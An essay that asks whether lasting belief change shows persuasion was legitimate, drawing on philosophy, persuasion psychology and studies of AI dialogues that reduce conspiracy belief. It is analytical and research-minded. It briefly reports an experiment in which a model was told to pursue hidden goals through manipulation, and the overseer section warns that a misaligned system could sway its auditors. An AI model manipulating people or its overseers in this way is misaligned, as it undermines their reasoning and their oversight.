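# Durability of belief change as evidence that persuasion was legitimate

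## What the question means and why lasting belief might seem a good sign

When one person persuades another, the new belief may fade within days or last for years. Psychologists measure this by questioning people right after the message and again weeks or months later. Durability, or persistence, is how much of the change in belief remains at the later measurement. A durable change might seem to show that the argument was sound and the persuasion fair, because one might expect the effect of a trick to wear off sooner than the effect of a good reason. Judging whether that inference holds takes both logic and experiment.

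Suppose two tenants in the same old building, Ruth and Daniel, both come to believe that their tap water contains too much lead. A neighbour gives Ruth a lab report on a sample from her own kitchen, and she compares the figure with the legal limit. Daniel is visited by a filter salesman, who lowers two iron electrodes into a glass of Daniel's water and switches on a current, turning the water brown. The brown is rust from the electrodes, and it would appear in almost any tap water, with or without lead. Two months later an interviewer asks both tenants whether the water is safe. Both say no, as firmly as on the first day, and both are right, because the building has lead pipes. The interviewer could not tell from their answers alone who had seen evidence and who had seen a trick.

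### Truth, truth-tracking and legitimacy

Truth-tracking persuasion uses a process that would probably have failed if the claim had been false. Ruth's persuasion meets that condition, since clean water would most likely have given a low reading and left her unconvinced. Daniel's does not, even though his belief is true, because the demonstration that convinced him was worthless as evidence.

The idea of tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), abridged from his 1981 book, Nozick adds two conditions for a true belief to count as knowledge: the person would not believe the claim if it were false, and would believe it if it were true. Both conditions concern only situations close to the actual one. One of his cases, taken from Gilbert Harman, is relevant to durability. Someone kills a country's dictator, and the first editions of the newspapers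 print the story. Then all the media falsely deny it, and everyone who meets the denial either believes it or no longer knows what to think. One man goes on believing the truth after everyone else has stopped. Nozick concludes that this man does not know the dictator was killed, because his belief lasted only by his happening to miss every denial.

Truth-tracking persuasion is a looser notion than Nozick's. It concerns the process rather than the resulting belief, and the word "probably" allows for bad luck. If the laboratory accidentally swaps two bottles, Ruth ends up with a false belief through a process that nearly always works.

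The Slate Star Codex blog essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* makes a similar point in everyday terms. It calls logical debate an "asymmetric weapon", stronger in the hands of whoever is right, while rhetoric and moving documentaries serve either side equally well. The essay makes this claim about ideal conditions, in which everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, and grants that such conditions may never occur. That is a large concession, because an argument favours the truth only to the extent that the listener can tell a good argument from a bad one.

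Legitimate persuasion works through reasons that the person can assess, without deceiving them or bypassing their judgement, though its conclusion may still be false. Philosophers don't agree on what separates it from manipulation. The theories collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) mostly treat manipulation as a bypassing of reason, as trickery or as pressure, and each has trouble with ordinary examples. Nagging and peer pressure are hardly hidden and need not involve any trick. A surgeon who mentions a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate has told no lie, yet some evidence suggests that more patients then choose the operation. Moti Gorin comes closest to the language of tracking when he defines manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", but the reasons available to a person can still support a false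 conclusion.

A few changes to the tenants' story show that legitimacy, a true conclusion and tracking the truth can each occur without the other two. Suppose the laboratory's instrument has drifted unnoticed and reads high on every sample, and the pipes are in fact plastic. Ruth's neighbour hands over the report in good faith and Ruth reads it with care. The persuasion is legitimate, but the conclusion is false, and the process would have led to the same conclusion whatever was in the water. Now suppose that a plumber has tested Daniel's pipes and would have kept quiet had they been clean. Thinking that Daniel will never read a table of figures, the plumber invents a story about a poisoned child on the floor above. This persuasion tracks the truth because it depends on what the plumber knows, but it is illegitimate because the story is a lie. If the plumber's usually reliable test goes wrong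 that day, the conclusion is also false, and the persuasion has only the tracking property. The salesman with the electrodes leads his customer to a true conclusion, but his persuasion is neither legitimate nor truth-tracking.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tests part of this distinction. It separates harm in the process, where manipulation undermines a person's reasoning whether or not it succeeds, from harm in the outcome, which depends on what the person ends up believing or doing. The researchers ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In one condition, they instructed the model, Gemini 3 Pro, to pursue a hidden goal with specified manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the hidden goal without directing it to use those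 techniques, and told it not to deceive. A control group read information cards. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how successfully it changed beliefs and behaviour. So the size of a change, measured minutes after a conversation, is a poor guide to the means that produced it. Its duration might be a better guide, but that needs a separate argument.

### Plato and Peirce on beliefs that stay

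The oldest such argument is in Plato's *Meno* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1924). Socrates says that a man who has never been to Larisa but has a correct opinion about the way there will guide travellers just as well as a man who knows the way. He then explains why knowledge is still prized more highly by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose works could move by themselves and would run off unless their owner fastened them (97e to 98a). True opinions likewise "run away out of the human soul" until the person fastens them with "causal reasoning", which means working out why the thing is so, and they then become knowledge and stay.

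Socrates claims in this passage that beliefs supported by reasoning last and that beliefs without it do not. Anyone who infers from a belief's durability that there were good reasons for it needs the second claim at least as much as the first. The second is also less certain, because Socrates is speaking only of true opinions, and nothing he says rules out that false opinions can last for other reasons.

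The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* gives the standard objection. A dogmatist's unsupported belief can be more stable than knowledge, because the dogmatist may cling to it despite good counter-evidence, while someone who believes for good reasons will tend to give way to better reasons on the other side. In 2000, Timothy Williamson defended a version of Plato's claim limited to people whose cognitive faculties are in good working order. The reply is that some healthy faculties serve survival rather than accuracy. A mechanism that makes people believe a predator is near whenever they hear a sudden noise will be wrong most of the time, and the beliefs may be very firm. Williamson's restriction would also be little use to the interviewer in the tenants' building, who can't know whose faculties were working well that day.

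In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), Charles S. Peirce described doubt as an uneasy state that people struggle to escape. He argued that the struggle stops as soon as they reach a firm belief, and that they are then "entirely satisfied, whether the belief be true or false". If he was right, feeling settled is not evidence that a belief is true, and how the person came to hold it matters instead.

Peirce compares four methods of settling belief. In the method of tenacity, a person picks an answer, repeats it and avoids whatever might disturb it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. In the method of authority, an institution does the same for a whole people by teaching one doctrine, keeping them ignorant of others and punishing dissent. The a priori method lets people talk freely and adopt what seems "agreeable to reason".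 Peirce thinks this makes inquiry resemble taste, which follows fashion. Only the method of science lets something outside human opinion settle the belief, so anyone who investigates far enough reaches the same answer.

Peirce did think that tenacity and authority eventually fail. The tenacious man meets people who think differently and realises that their opinions may be as good as his own. Under authority, a few people notice that other countries and other centuries held quite different doctrines, and that they hold their own only because of how they happened to be brought up. But this failure can take a very long time. Leaving aside the geological epochs, Peirce writes, "there are no periods of time so vast" as those that some organised faiths have lasted, with creeds that change too slowly for anyone to notice in a lifetime.

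So Peirce does offer an argument from durability, but it applies only to beliefs that survive open contact with people who disagree, over a very long time. A belief that people still hold when surveyed after two months need not have met either condition. Daniel, for example, might still hold his belief then only because he hadn't talked to a plumber.

### How much remains, and what that is evidence for

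Experimenters work with much shorter spans and can be more exact about them. The retention ratio compares the effect of a message at two times:

retention ratio = effect at follow-up ÷ immediate effect

The immediate and remaining effects must both be measured as differences from a control group, and in the same people. Suppose participants rate their belief in a claim from 0 to 100, and everyone starts at 40 on average. Right after the message, the persuaded group averages 60, while the control group, which read something unrelated, still averages 40. The immediate effect is 20 points. Two months later the persuaded group averages 56, but the control group has risen to 48 because the claim has been in the news. The remaining effect is 8 points, and the retention ratio is 8 ÷ 20, or 0.4. A researcher who ignored the control group would calculate 16 ÷ 20, or 0.8, which is twice as high.

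Requiring the same people in both measurements guards against attrition, the loss of participants between the first measurement and the follow-up. If only half come back, and that half had initially moved by just 10 points, then their 8 remaining points are 0.8 of what they gained, not 0.4. Attrition can distort the figure in the other direction just as easily.

A ratio of 0.4 may mean that everybody kept two-fifths of the change, or that two-fifths of the people kept all of it and the rest kept none. It also doesn't show how large the change was. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of political conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained after one month.

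To treat durability as evidence one needs a second quantity. First, set a threshold: say that a change "lasts" if at least half of it remains after two months. The likelihood ratio is then

likelihood ratio = P(lasts | truth-tracking) ÷ P(lasts | not truth-tracking)

The numerator is the probability that a change of belief lasts when the persuasion tracked the truth, and the denominator is the same probability when it did not. Suppose 90% of truth-tracking persuasion lasts. If 90% of the other kind also lasts, the ratio is 1 and durability is not evidence either way. If only 30% of the other kind lasts, the ratio is 3 and durability is a moderately good sign. The ratio is also 3 if the figures are 30% and 10%, so durability can count in favour of an argument even when the effects of most good arguments fade. If dogmatic beliefs outlive reasoned ones, as the objection to Plato holds, the ratio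 is below 1 and durability is a reason for suspicion.

An experiment that follows up only people who heard good evidence can estimate the top line but not the bottom one. Psychologists have long held that careful thought about a message makes the resulting attitude last, which gives some theoretical support to the hope for a high top line. But people can also think carefully about a false message, and that would raise the bottom line too. Persuasion can also track the truth without being legitimate. The plumber's lie, for example, belongs in the top line, although nobody would call it fair. One can write the same ratio with "legitimate" in place of "truth-tracking", but its value may be different.

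Any persuasion that someone follows up can then go into one of four boxes, here filled in with the two tenants:

| | The change lasts | The change fades |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-tracking | Ruth still thinks the water unsafe and remembers the laboratory's figure | Ruth forgets the report and drifts back to assuming that the water is fine |
| Not truth-tracking | Daniel still pictures the brown glass, and by now he owns a filter | The picture loses its force, or a plumber explains the electrodes |

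If lasting belief is a sign of legitimate persuasion, most cases should fall in the top left and bottom right boxes. Cases in the other two count against that inference. The top right box, where legitimate persuasion fades, is the easier of those two to overlook. Ruth forgot the evidence in the report, but it is as good as it was on the day she read it, so it would be wrong to conclude from her fading belief that her neighbour tricked her.

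### The overseer's problem

The question matters in practice for people who oversee AI systems, because they must judge arguments they cannot fully check, from systems that argue very well and often know more than they do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, in text conversations about British policy. The AI moved people 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. It wrote 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54, and when it was limited to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from supplying more information than a person can, which is also more than a listener can easily verify. The paper warns that a system with misaligned objectives could sway the people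 who audit it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts manipulation among the ways AI systems might evade oversight. Overseers still need to be open to persuasion, because an honest system will sometimes have to convince them of something true and surprising, such as a fault in a design that every engineer had passed. Durability is an attractive test because it requires no expertise. The overseer could wait some weeks, reconsider the question and see whether the argument still convinces them. How much that would reveal depends on the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which the overseer cannot determine by introspection, since Daniel feels as sure as Ruth does.

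## Experiments in which careful thought made persuasion last

The best psychological case for trusting a lasting belief comes from a theory about how people think when someone tries to persuade them. By the late 1970s, persuasion researchers had many findings but little agreement about what they meant. Expert speakers, for example, were more persuasive than others in some experiments, equally persuasive in others and less persuasive in a few. The American psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo reviewed the studies of how long persuasion lasts and noticed that opinions seemed to last longer when people had thought about the arguments than when they had reacted to something else, such as an attractive speaker.

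Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, built a general theory on that pattern. Elaboration is the amount of issue-relevant thinking a person does about a message. People who are both motivated and able to do a lot of it follow the central route, examining the arguments and judging the proposal on its merits. People who lack either motivation or ability take the peripheral route and rely on a cue, such as an expert's name or the number of points. Most persuasion falls between these extremes. Effort doesn't make the route central unless the thinking is about the issue itself. Petty and Cacioppo give the example of a student who hasn't learned the material for a multiple-choice exam and picks "b" because he has already marked "c" twice.

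In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) produced both routes to persuasion with one proposal, that students should have to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Some students heard that the exam might start the following year, and others that it might start in ten years, after they had left. They then heard strong or weak arguments for it from a source with high or low expertise. How far students were persuaded depended mostly on the quality of the arguments if they might have to take the exam, and mostly on the source's expertise if they would not.

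### Why thinking should make an attitude last

The model's seventh postulate is that attitudes formed by the central route last longer, predict behaviour better and resist opposing messages better. The explanation starts with rehearsal. To weigh each argument, a reader has to recall what she already knows about the subject and compare the two. Someone persuaded only because she likes the speaker may think about the subject just once.

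Repeated comparison strengthens the links between the new conclusion and the reader's other beliefs, and makes the whole set more consistent. It also makes the attitude and the reasons for it come to mind more easily. If an interviewer asks about the subject weeks later and she thinks before answering, she will tend to find the same reasons and give the same answer. If she answers without thinking, she can still easily recall the attitude itself. When someone argues the other side, she can draw on those reasons to reply.

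Petty and Cacioppo suggest that confidence may also help persuasion last. People who notice that they have thought hard about a question may trust their answer more and be less willing to give it up. Because this effect depends on how much thinking people believe they have done, it would be just as strong if they had thought poorly.

The prediction concerns people who read the same message and changed their minds to the same degree. Petty and Cacioppo allow that the peripheral route can also produce lasting attitudes through enough repetition, as in advertising and political posters. They also suggest that buying a product can make people think more about what they later hear about it, which can make their attitude last. That could happen to Daniel, who bought the salesman's filter after watching his tap water turn brown. The model also implies that persuasion should fade sooner when arguments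 arrive too fast to think over, but when researchers compared AI's rapid arguments with human ones, the effects of the AI's arguments did not fade faster.

### What happened when researchers measured again

Chaiken (1980) compared how a message's content and its source affect persuasion. In one experiment, people who were highly involved in the topic changed their opinions slightly more after five arguments from an unlikable communicator than after one argument from a likable one. The reverse was true for people with little involvement. Opinion changes that came from the message's content also lasted better than those that came from its source.

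Haugtvedt and Petty, in *Personality and Persuasion* (1992), compared people high and low in need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. In their first study, both groups saw an advertisement for an unfamiliar telephone answering machine and formed similarly favourable attitudes. Two days later, the people high in need for cognition had kept more of that attitude. In the second study, a message convinced both groups that a food additive was unsafe, and a second message then argued that it was safe. The people high in need for cognition gave up less of their new belief.

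The strength of this design is that both groups moved equally at first, so a larger initial change can't explain why one ended further along. But two days is a short delay, and because researchers can't randomly assign people to enjoy thinking, the groups may also have differed in memory or education. The second study also shows that resistance can preserve a false belief, since the more thoughtful group was the one that stayed wrong if the additive was in fact safe.

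Later replications have mostly tested an earlier step, whether people who enjoy thinking (those high in "need for cognition") are more sensitive to the quality of arguments. Cacioppo and colleagues reported in 1983 that they are. Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) repeated the test with 2,365 participants in *Many Labs 3*. Strong arguments persuaded people more than weak ones, but the gap was not reliably wider among people high in need for cognition. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

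Petty and Cacioppo replied that the replication had used a poor version of the procedure, and Luttrell, Petty and Xu obtained the original pattern with a revised one. Ebersole and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, ran the revised version in nine places with 1,219 people and found the same pattern, but the effect was much smaller than in the study they were repeating. These projects measured attitudes only once, so they did not test the two-day result. Thinking probably does help persuasion last, but the size of the benefit is not settled.

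### What makes an argument "strong"

Even a large benefit would not by itself show that lasting beliefs tend to come from good arguments, and the way these experiments define a strong argument makes that conclusion harder to draw. Petty and Cacioppo choose their arguments by pretest. They ask people to think about a message and list their thoughts, and they call the message strong if most of the thoughts are favourable and weak if most are unfavourable.

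The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe objected that this makes one of the model's main claims true by definition. *A Normative and Empirical Approach to Petty and Cacioppo's "Strong" and "Weak" Arguments* (2002), from a conference on argumentation, quotes him comparing the announcement that strong arguments persuade careful thinkers better than weak ones to an announcement that bachelors have been found to be unmarried. If an experiment came out the other way, the researchers would conclude that they had picked the wrong arguments. The textbook site A First Look reports a similar charge from Paul Mongeau and James Stiff, who hold that nobody can properly test the theory until it specifies what makes an argument strong. The objection means that "strong" in these papers should not be read as "sound", but it doesn't apply to the claim about durability, since no definition guarantees that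 people's thoughts will still influence them two days later.

One of the standard strong arguments for the comprehensive exam cites a five-year study at Duke University, where grades supposedly rose by 31% after the university introduced such an exam, compared with 8% at similar universities without one. A student who thinks carefully about those figures has good reason to be impressed, and the experiment works equally well whether or not the study took place. Petty and Cacioppo write that researchers can construct strong arguments "even if that requires fabricating information". A First Look suggests that Thomas Nilsen, who held that persuasion must leave people free, would regard central-route appeals, which persuade through careful thought, as ethical. But these appeals can use invented statistics, which deceive even a listener who weighs them carefully.

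Under the model, which information is relevant also depends on the person. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement that shows two riders in majestic mountains and lists twenty reasons to buy the brand. For older smokers who worry about their health, information about tar might be central. For teenage smokers who want to impress their friends, the rugged scenery might matter most, and it could then produce many favourable thoughts and a lasting change of attitude. By the model's standard, these teenagers are judging the cigarettes on their merits, even though the scenery is not evidence of any truth about smoking.

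Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, distinguished argument strength, which is how likely it seems that the proposal would have the promised consequence, from argument valence, which is how desirable that consequence would be. The pretests mix the two together. When Areni and Lutz had people rate Petty and Cacioppo's arguments, the "strong" and "weak" sets differed in valence but not in strength. For instance, one of the weak arguments is that the exam would make students more anxious, which most students would plainly not want. Truth-tracking depends on argument strength, because a consequence isn't more likely just because people want it.

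### Careful thought in the service of a motive

Petty and Cacioppo distinguish relatively objective elaboration, which brings out both the merits of good arguments and the flaws in bad ones, from biased elaboration, which favours one side from the start. A couple choosing their first mortgage will probably think objectively, because they want the best loan and don't mind which bank offers it. Parents wondering whether their children are delinquents will find it harder. In *Attitude Change*, a review of the field, Wood (2000) names three motives behind attitude change and resistance, only one of which is the wish for a valid understanding. The others concern the self and the rewards and punishments that other people can provide. Biased elaboration also involves rehearsal and new links, so Petty and Cacioppo's model gives no reason to expect the resulting attitudes to fade faster.

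Psychologists can produce such one-sided thinking through induced compliance, a procedure in which they get people to write an essay in favour of something they oppose and then measure their attitudes. The usual explanation for the shift that follows is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having freely acted against one's own view, which people can relieve by changing the view. Cancino-Montecinos, Björklund and Lindholm (2018), in *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation*, used the procedure with students at Stockholm University. They invented a proposal that students should lose 20% of their monthly aid for each exam they failed, and hid a question about it in an online survey. About nine days later, the students came to a laboratory for what they thought were cognitive tests. While the computer started up, the experimenter asked whether they would mind helping with a university survey.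 They were told in the instructions that enough people had already argued against the proposal, and were asked to write an essay in favour.

On a scale from 0 to 7, the students' average support was 0.58 before the essay, 1.33 straight after it and 1.25 about six days later. The researchers used paired t-tests to check whether the same students' scores had changed by more than chance would explain. The increase from the start was significant both straight after the essay (t = 5.30) and at the last measurement (t = 4.49), but the small drop between those two measurements was not (t = 0.86, p = 0.39). About nine-tenths of the initial increase remained (0.67 of 0.75 points), although nobody had given the students any new evidence about student aid.

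The experiment had no control group, so that figure is not a proper retention ratio. The researchers had also excluded eleven students who favoured the proposal at the outset. When a study keeps only people with low first scores, their average tends to rise a little at the next measurement even if nothing persuades them, because some of them scored unusually low by chance. The shift was also uneven, with 41 of the 106 students in the analysis becoming more favourable, 59 not changing and 6 becoming less favourable.

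A much larger project, reported by Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, had the missing comparison. It recruited 4,898 participants through 39 laboratories in 19 countries, and most of the laboratories used an increase in tuition fees as the topic. Students who wrote in favour of a policy they opposed ended up favouring it more than students who wrote a neutral essay. Whether the experimenter had stressed that they were free to refuse made no significant difference. This is a problem for the dissonance explanation, since dissonance should be stronger when people feel they have chosen. The main analyses kept participants who had ignored the essay instructions, whereas earlier studies, including the one in Stockholm, had usually dropped them. Such people may be the hardest to persuade. Nearly all the laboratories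 measured attitudes at least a week before the essay and again straight after it, but they did not question the students later, so the evidence that the shift lasts a week still comes from the smaller experiment.

If dissonance is not the cause, self-persuasion is a plausible alternative. Someone who has to argue for a fee increase searches her memory for points in its favour, puts them into her own words and connects them with her other beliefs. These steps should make an attitude last, but here the experimenter chose which side she would argue. Some of the students may have overlooked real advantages and been right to change their minds. But people can find something to say for almost any policy, and the same instructions would have had them look for advantages in a worthless one. The persuasion was therefore not truth-tracking. It was also not fully legitimate, because the students did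 not know why they were writing.

### Does scrutiny favour good arguments on average?

Defenders of the central route can accept all of this and still claim, more modestly, that careful thought makes a belief more likely both to be true and to last. Petty and Cacioppo compare careful listeners to a student who has studied hard for an exam. He may still answer wrongly, but his answers are more likely to be correct and stable than those of a student who guesses from the pattern of answer letters. If the same holds for persuasion in general, lasting beliefs should be true somewhat more often than short-lived ones.

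Some evidence supports this and partly answers O'Keefe. In the analytical half of the 2002 conference paper, two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, assessed eighteen of Petty and Cacioppo's arguments with a checklist unrelated to persuasiveness. They considered, for example, whether an effect might have some other explanation. Their answers were 90% favourable and 3% unfavourable for the strong arguments, and 71% favourable and 25% unfavourable for the weak ones. So the arguments that had evoked favourable thoughts in pretests were also better by an independent standard, and the two sets differed in strength as well as valence. The result is encouraging, but it concerns only how well the stated evidence supports the conclusion. When asked whether there was reason to doubt the rise in grades at Duke, the judges answered no. They were assessing the argument as written, and would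 presumably have said the same of an invented study.

The other half of the paper is less encouraging. Sixty students at the University of Nijmegen read arguments for a proposed oral exam, either at their own university the following year or at another university in about ten years. Half of them read a version with deliberate flaws. One flawed argument credited such an exam with raising grades at a university that had replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. Another supported a claim about graduates' salaries with a single example from a hotel and catering school. Both versions listed the same benefits and differed only in the support for them. The flawed arguments persuaded the students as well as the sound ones did, even when the exam would affect them personally. Only two of the 302 thoughts that the students wrote down mentioned a flaw.

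With fifteen students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in attitudes. The count of two in 302 is harder to dismiss, since the researchers had tested the material beforehand to check that readers could see the weaknesses. People with more time or training would surely do better, but motivation alone did not make these students good judges of evidence. Later questioning also may not reveal what an attitude was based on. Tormala and Rucker (2025) point out in *Attitudes* that people often forget much of the information behind an attitude while keeping the attitude itself.

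The modest claim can be put into numbers. Suppose that a change of belief lasts 60% of the time when people have thought carefully and 20% of the time when they haven't, and that nothing else affects how long it lasts. Suppose also that careful thought is behind 80% of truth-tracking persuasion and 40% of the rest. Then:

P(lasts | truth-tracking) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52

P(lasts | not truth-tracking) = 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36

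The likelihood ratio is 0.52 ÷ 0.36, or about 1.4. These invented figures favor the central route, because they assume that careful thought triples the chance that a belief lasts and is twice as common when persuasion tracks the truth. Even so, someone who began with even odds that the persuasion was truth-tracking would raise that probability only to about 59% on learning that the belief had lasted. A persuader can also undermine the second assumption more easily than the first. A liar who supplies detailed, relevant and false evidence gives people plenty to think about, and careful thought is one of the conditions for the sleeper effect, in which a message that people had reason to distrust gains influence over time. If false messages receive as much careful thought as true ones, the ratio in this example falls to 1.

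## AI dialogues that lowered conspiracy belief for two months

In one widely reported experiment, detailed and mostly accurate evidence seems to have changed people's minds for at least two months. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average and had hardly recovered two months later. Many psychologists had expected evidence to fail with such people because they thought conspiracy beliefs met needs, such as feeling in control or unique. Ethan Porter, a political scientist who had no part in the study, told Science in *AI chatbot shows promise in talking people out of conspiracy theories* (2024) that the dialogues stood out because they "worked so well for so long".

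### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited American adults from an online panel of paid survey takers. Each participant described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo summarized the answer in one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), with 50 meaning uncertain. The researchers excluded people who had not named an actual conspiracy theory, had rated it below 50 or had received an inaccurate summary. This left 774 people in the first study, by the original count.

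A random 60% of the participants then discussed the theory with the AI. The model was given each participant's statement, reasons and rating, and was told to "very effectively persuade" the person to give up the theory. The exchange had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average, and the model's replies often ran to hundreds of words. The dialogue format let the model answer the specific evidence each person cited, which a standard leaflet against the same theory could not do.

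The other 40% talked to the same model about the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. The study needed this control group because it had excluded everyone with a low first rating. That exclusion alone would tend to lower the average a little at the next measurement, the reverse of the problem in the Stockholm experiment.

Belief fell by 21% among people who had discussed their theory and by 1% in the control group. The difference was 16.8 points on the 100-point scale. In the first group, 27.4% ended below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group. A second study with slightly different questions found a difference of 12.3 points. Across the two studies, the effect was 10.6 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 presidential election and 11.8 points for theories about the COVID-19 pandemic. It was smaller among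 people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world (5.8 points).

To check whether the AI had argued honestly, Costello and colleagues hired a professional fact-checker to assess all 128 claims in a set of example conversations covering the main kinds of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 of them true (99.2%), one misleading and none false. That is a good record, but a list of true statements can still mislead if it omits contrary evidence, and nothing in the model's instructions encouraged it to include such evidence. Little important evidence would be missing from a conversation about a faked Moon landing, but a participant with a vaguer suspicion, such as one about what a government knew in advance, might have deserved a more balanced account.

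### What remained after ten days and two months

The researchers contacted participants in the first study again after ten days, when 631 people re-rated their theory, and after two months, when 529 did. Average belief had barely moved since the end of the conversation. The estimated change was about 0.6 points at ten days and 0.03 points at two months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.3 points either way for the second figure. If belief had drifted back by the full 2.3 points, about 86% of the original 16.8-point effect would have remained. This percentage is approximate because the researchers tested for a change over time and did not divide the gap between the groups at two months by the gap among the same people on the first day.

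About a third of the participants were missing by the two-month follow-up. The proportions were nearly equal in the two groups (32.1% and 31.1%), and the treated people who dropped out had started with about the same belief as those who stayed. For a follow-up that 14% of people missed, the researchers also tried the harsher assumption that everyone missing had fully returned to their starting belief. The effect would still have been 12.7 points. Under the same assumption, about 11 points would remain at two months. So attrition could explain some of the apparent durability, but hardly most of it.

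The conversations also reduced belief in conspiracy theories that were not discussed. Participants in the first study had rated 15 popular conspiracy theories beforehand. Belief in the undiscussed theories they had initially believed fell by 9.4 points in the treated group and 3.3 in the control group, a gap of about 6.1 points. Two months later the gap was 5.3 points. A participant who had merely conceded a point about one building or one photograph would have had no obvious reason to doubt the other theories.

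Costello and colleagues write that the durability of the change suggests participants "seriously considered and internalized" the arguments, in line with the central route in Petty and Cacioppo's model. This inference is more careful than concluding from durability that the new beliefs are true, and it has some support. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking changed their beliefs more, although they filled it in at the follow-up, when the conversation might already have influenced their answers. But the Stockholm students also kept most of their change for six days after writing one-sided essays they had been assigned. The researchers therefore needed to vary the AI conversations to learn what had changed people's minds.

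### The correction

In June 2026 Science issued an expression of concern about the paper, a notice that warns readers of possible problems while a journal looks into them. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the rules for screening participants in the manuscript did not match those in the published analysis code, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. Some of the inconsistency is visible in the accepted manuscript, where the abstract gives 2,190 participants but the samples in the methods section add up to 2,327.

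The authors had reported the problems to the journal themselves. Costello told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that none of the findings would change. In the same article, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. He argued that journals should rerun authors' code before accepting a paper.

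In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand added corrected tables to the paper's 2024 public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. After the correction, 748 people pass the screening in the first study, down from 774, and 1,346 in the second, down from 1,553. The main analyses use the 2,044 who rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The archive's summary still includes both headline findings, the fall of about 20% and its persistence for two months. It does not restate the follow-up estimates, and the detailed ledger of corrections is in a separate package on Zenodo, another data repository, so the persistence figures given above are from 2024 and their exact values may have changed. The archive is also the researchers' own work, and according to the June notice, the journal was evaluating the new results.

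None of this gives much reason to doubt that the conversations lowered belief on the day. Other teams have found the same with other topics, including Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), working in the Netherlands and Germany, in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. The two-month finding has less support, since most of the later experiments measured belief only at the end of the session. One exception is *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, from the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. The study's summary describes the reduction as durable too.

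### Which part of the conversation changed people's minds

Features of an AI dialogue other than its evidence might persuade someone. The AI may seem neutral, it is patient and polite, and it produces a lot of fluent text. In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand changed these features one at a time. The first of their two experiments, with 1,290 conspiracy believers and GPT-4, compared seven variations with a baseline dialogue like the original. The second, with 903 believers and the later model GPT-5.2, compared the dialogue with a single tailored message and with a conversation on an unrelated topic.

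| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Baseline dialogue | 10.9 |
| AI informs and does not try to persuade | 11.6 |
| AI keeps its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The rated statement omits the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
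| Participants rate their belief before explaining their evidence | 10.3 |
| AI persuades without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Baseline dialogue | 14.6 |
| One tailored message | 11.8 |
| Unrelated conversation | 1.4 |

Only removing the evidence made a clear difference. In that version the AI still told participants that their theory was false, but it relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. In 91% of these conversations, the AI began by asking the participant to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of the September 11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Belief still fell by 3.8 points, but the appeals may have caused only part of that fall. The first experiment had no unrelated conversation for comparison,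 and in the second experiment belief fell by 1.4 points after a chat about pets, firefighters or hospitals.

Two versions of the dialogue came close to removing rapport alone. When the researchers told the model to inform people without trying to persuade them, it did much less to validate their feelings and find common ground, while its use of evidence hardly changed. Asking for short replies changed the replies in the same way, but also halved the number of words. In both versions, belief fell about as much as in the baseline dialogue. Replacing the exchange with a single message kept an estimated 79% of the effect (plausible range 58% to 100%), so the back-and-forth may add something.

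These comparisons could reliably detect only large differences. In the first experiment, a feature would have had to account for 6 or 7 points, more than half of the baseline effect, for the researchers to count on detecting its removal. Rapport might therefore still contribute a few points. The version without evidence also removed several things at once, including precise figures, citations and logical argument, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

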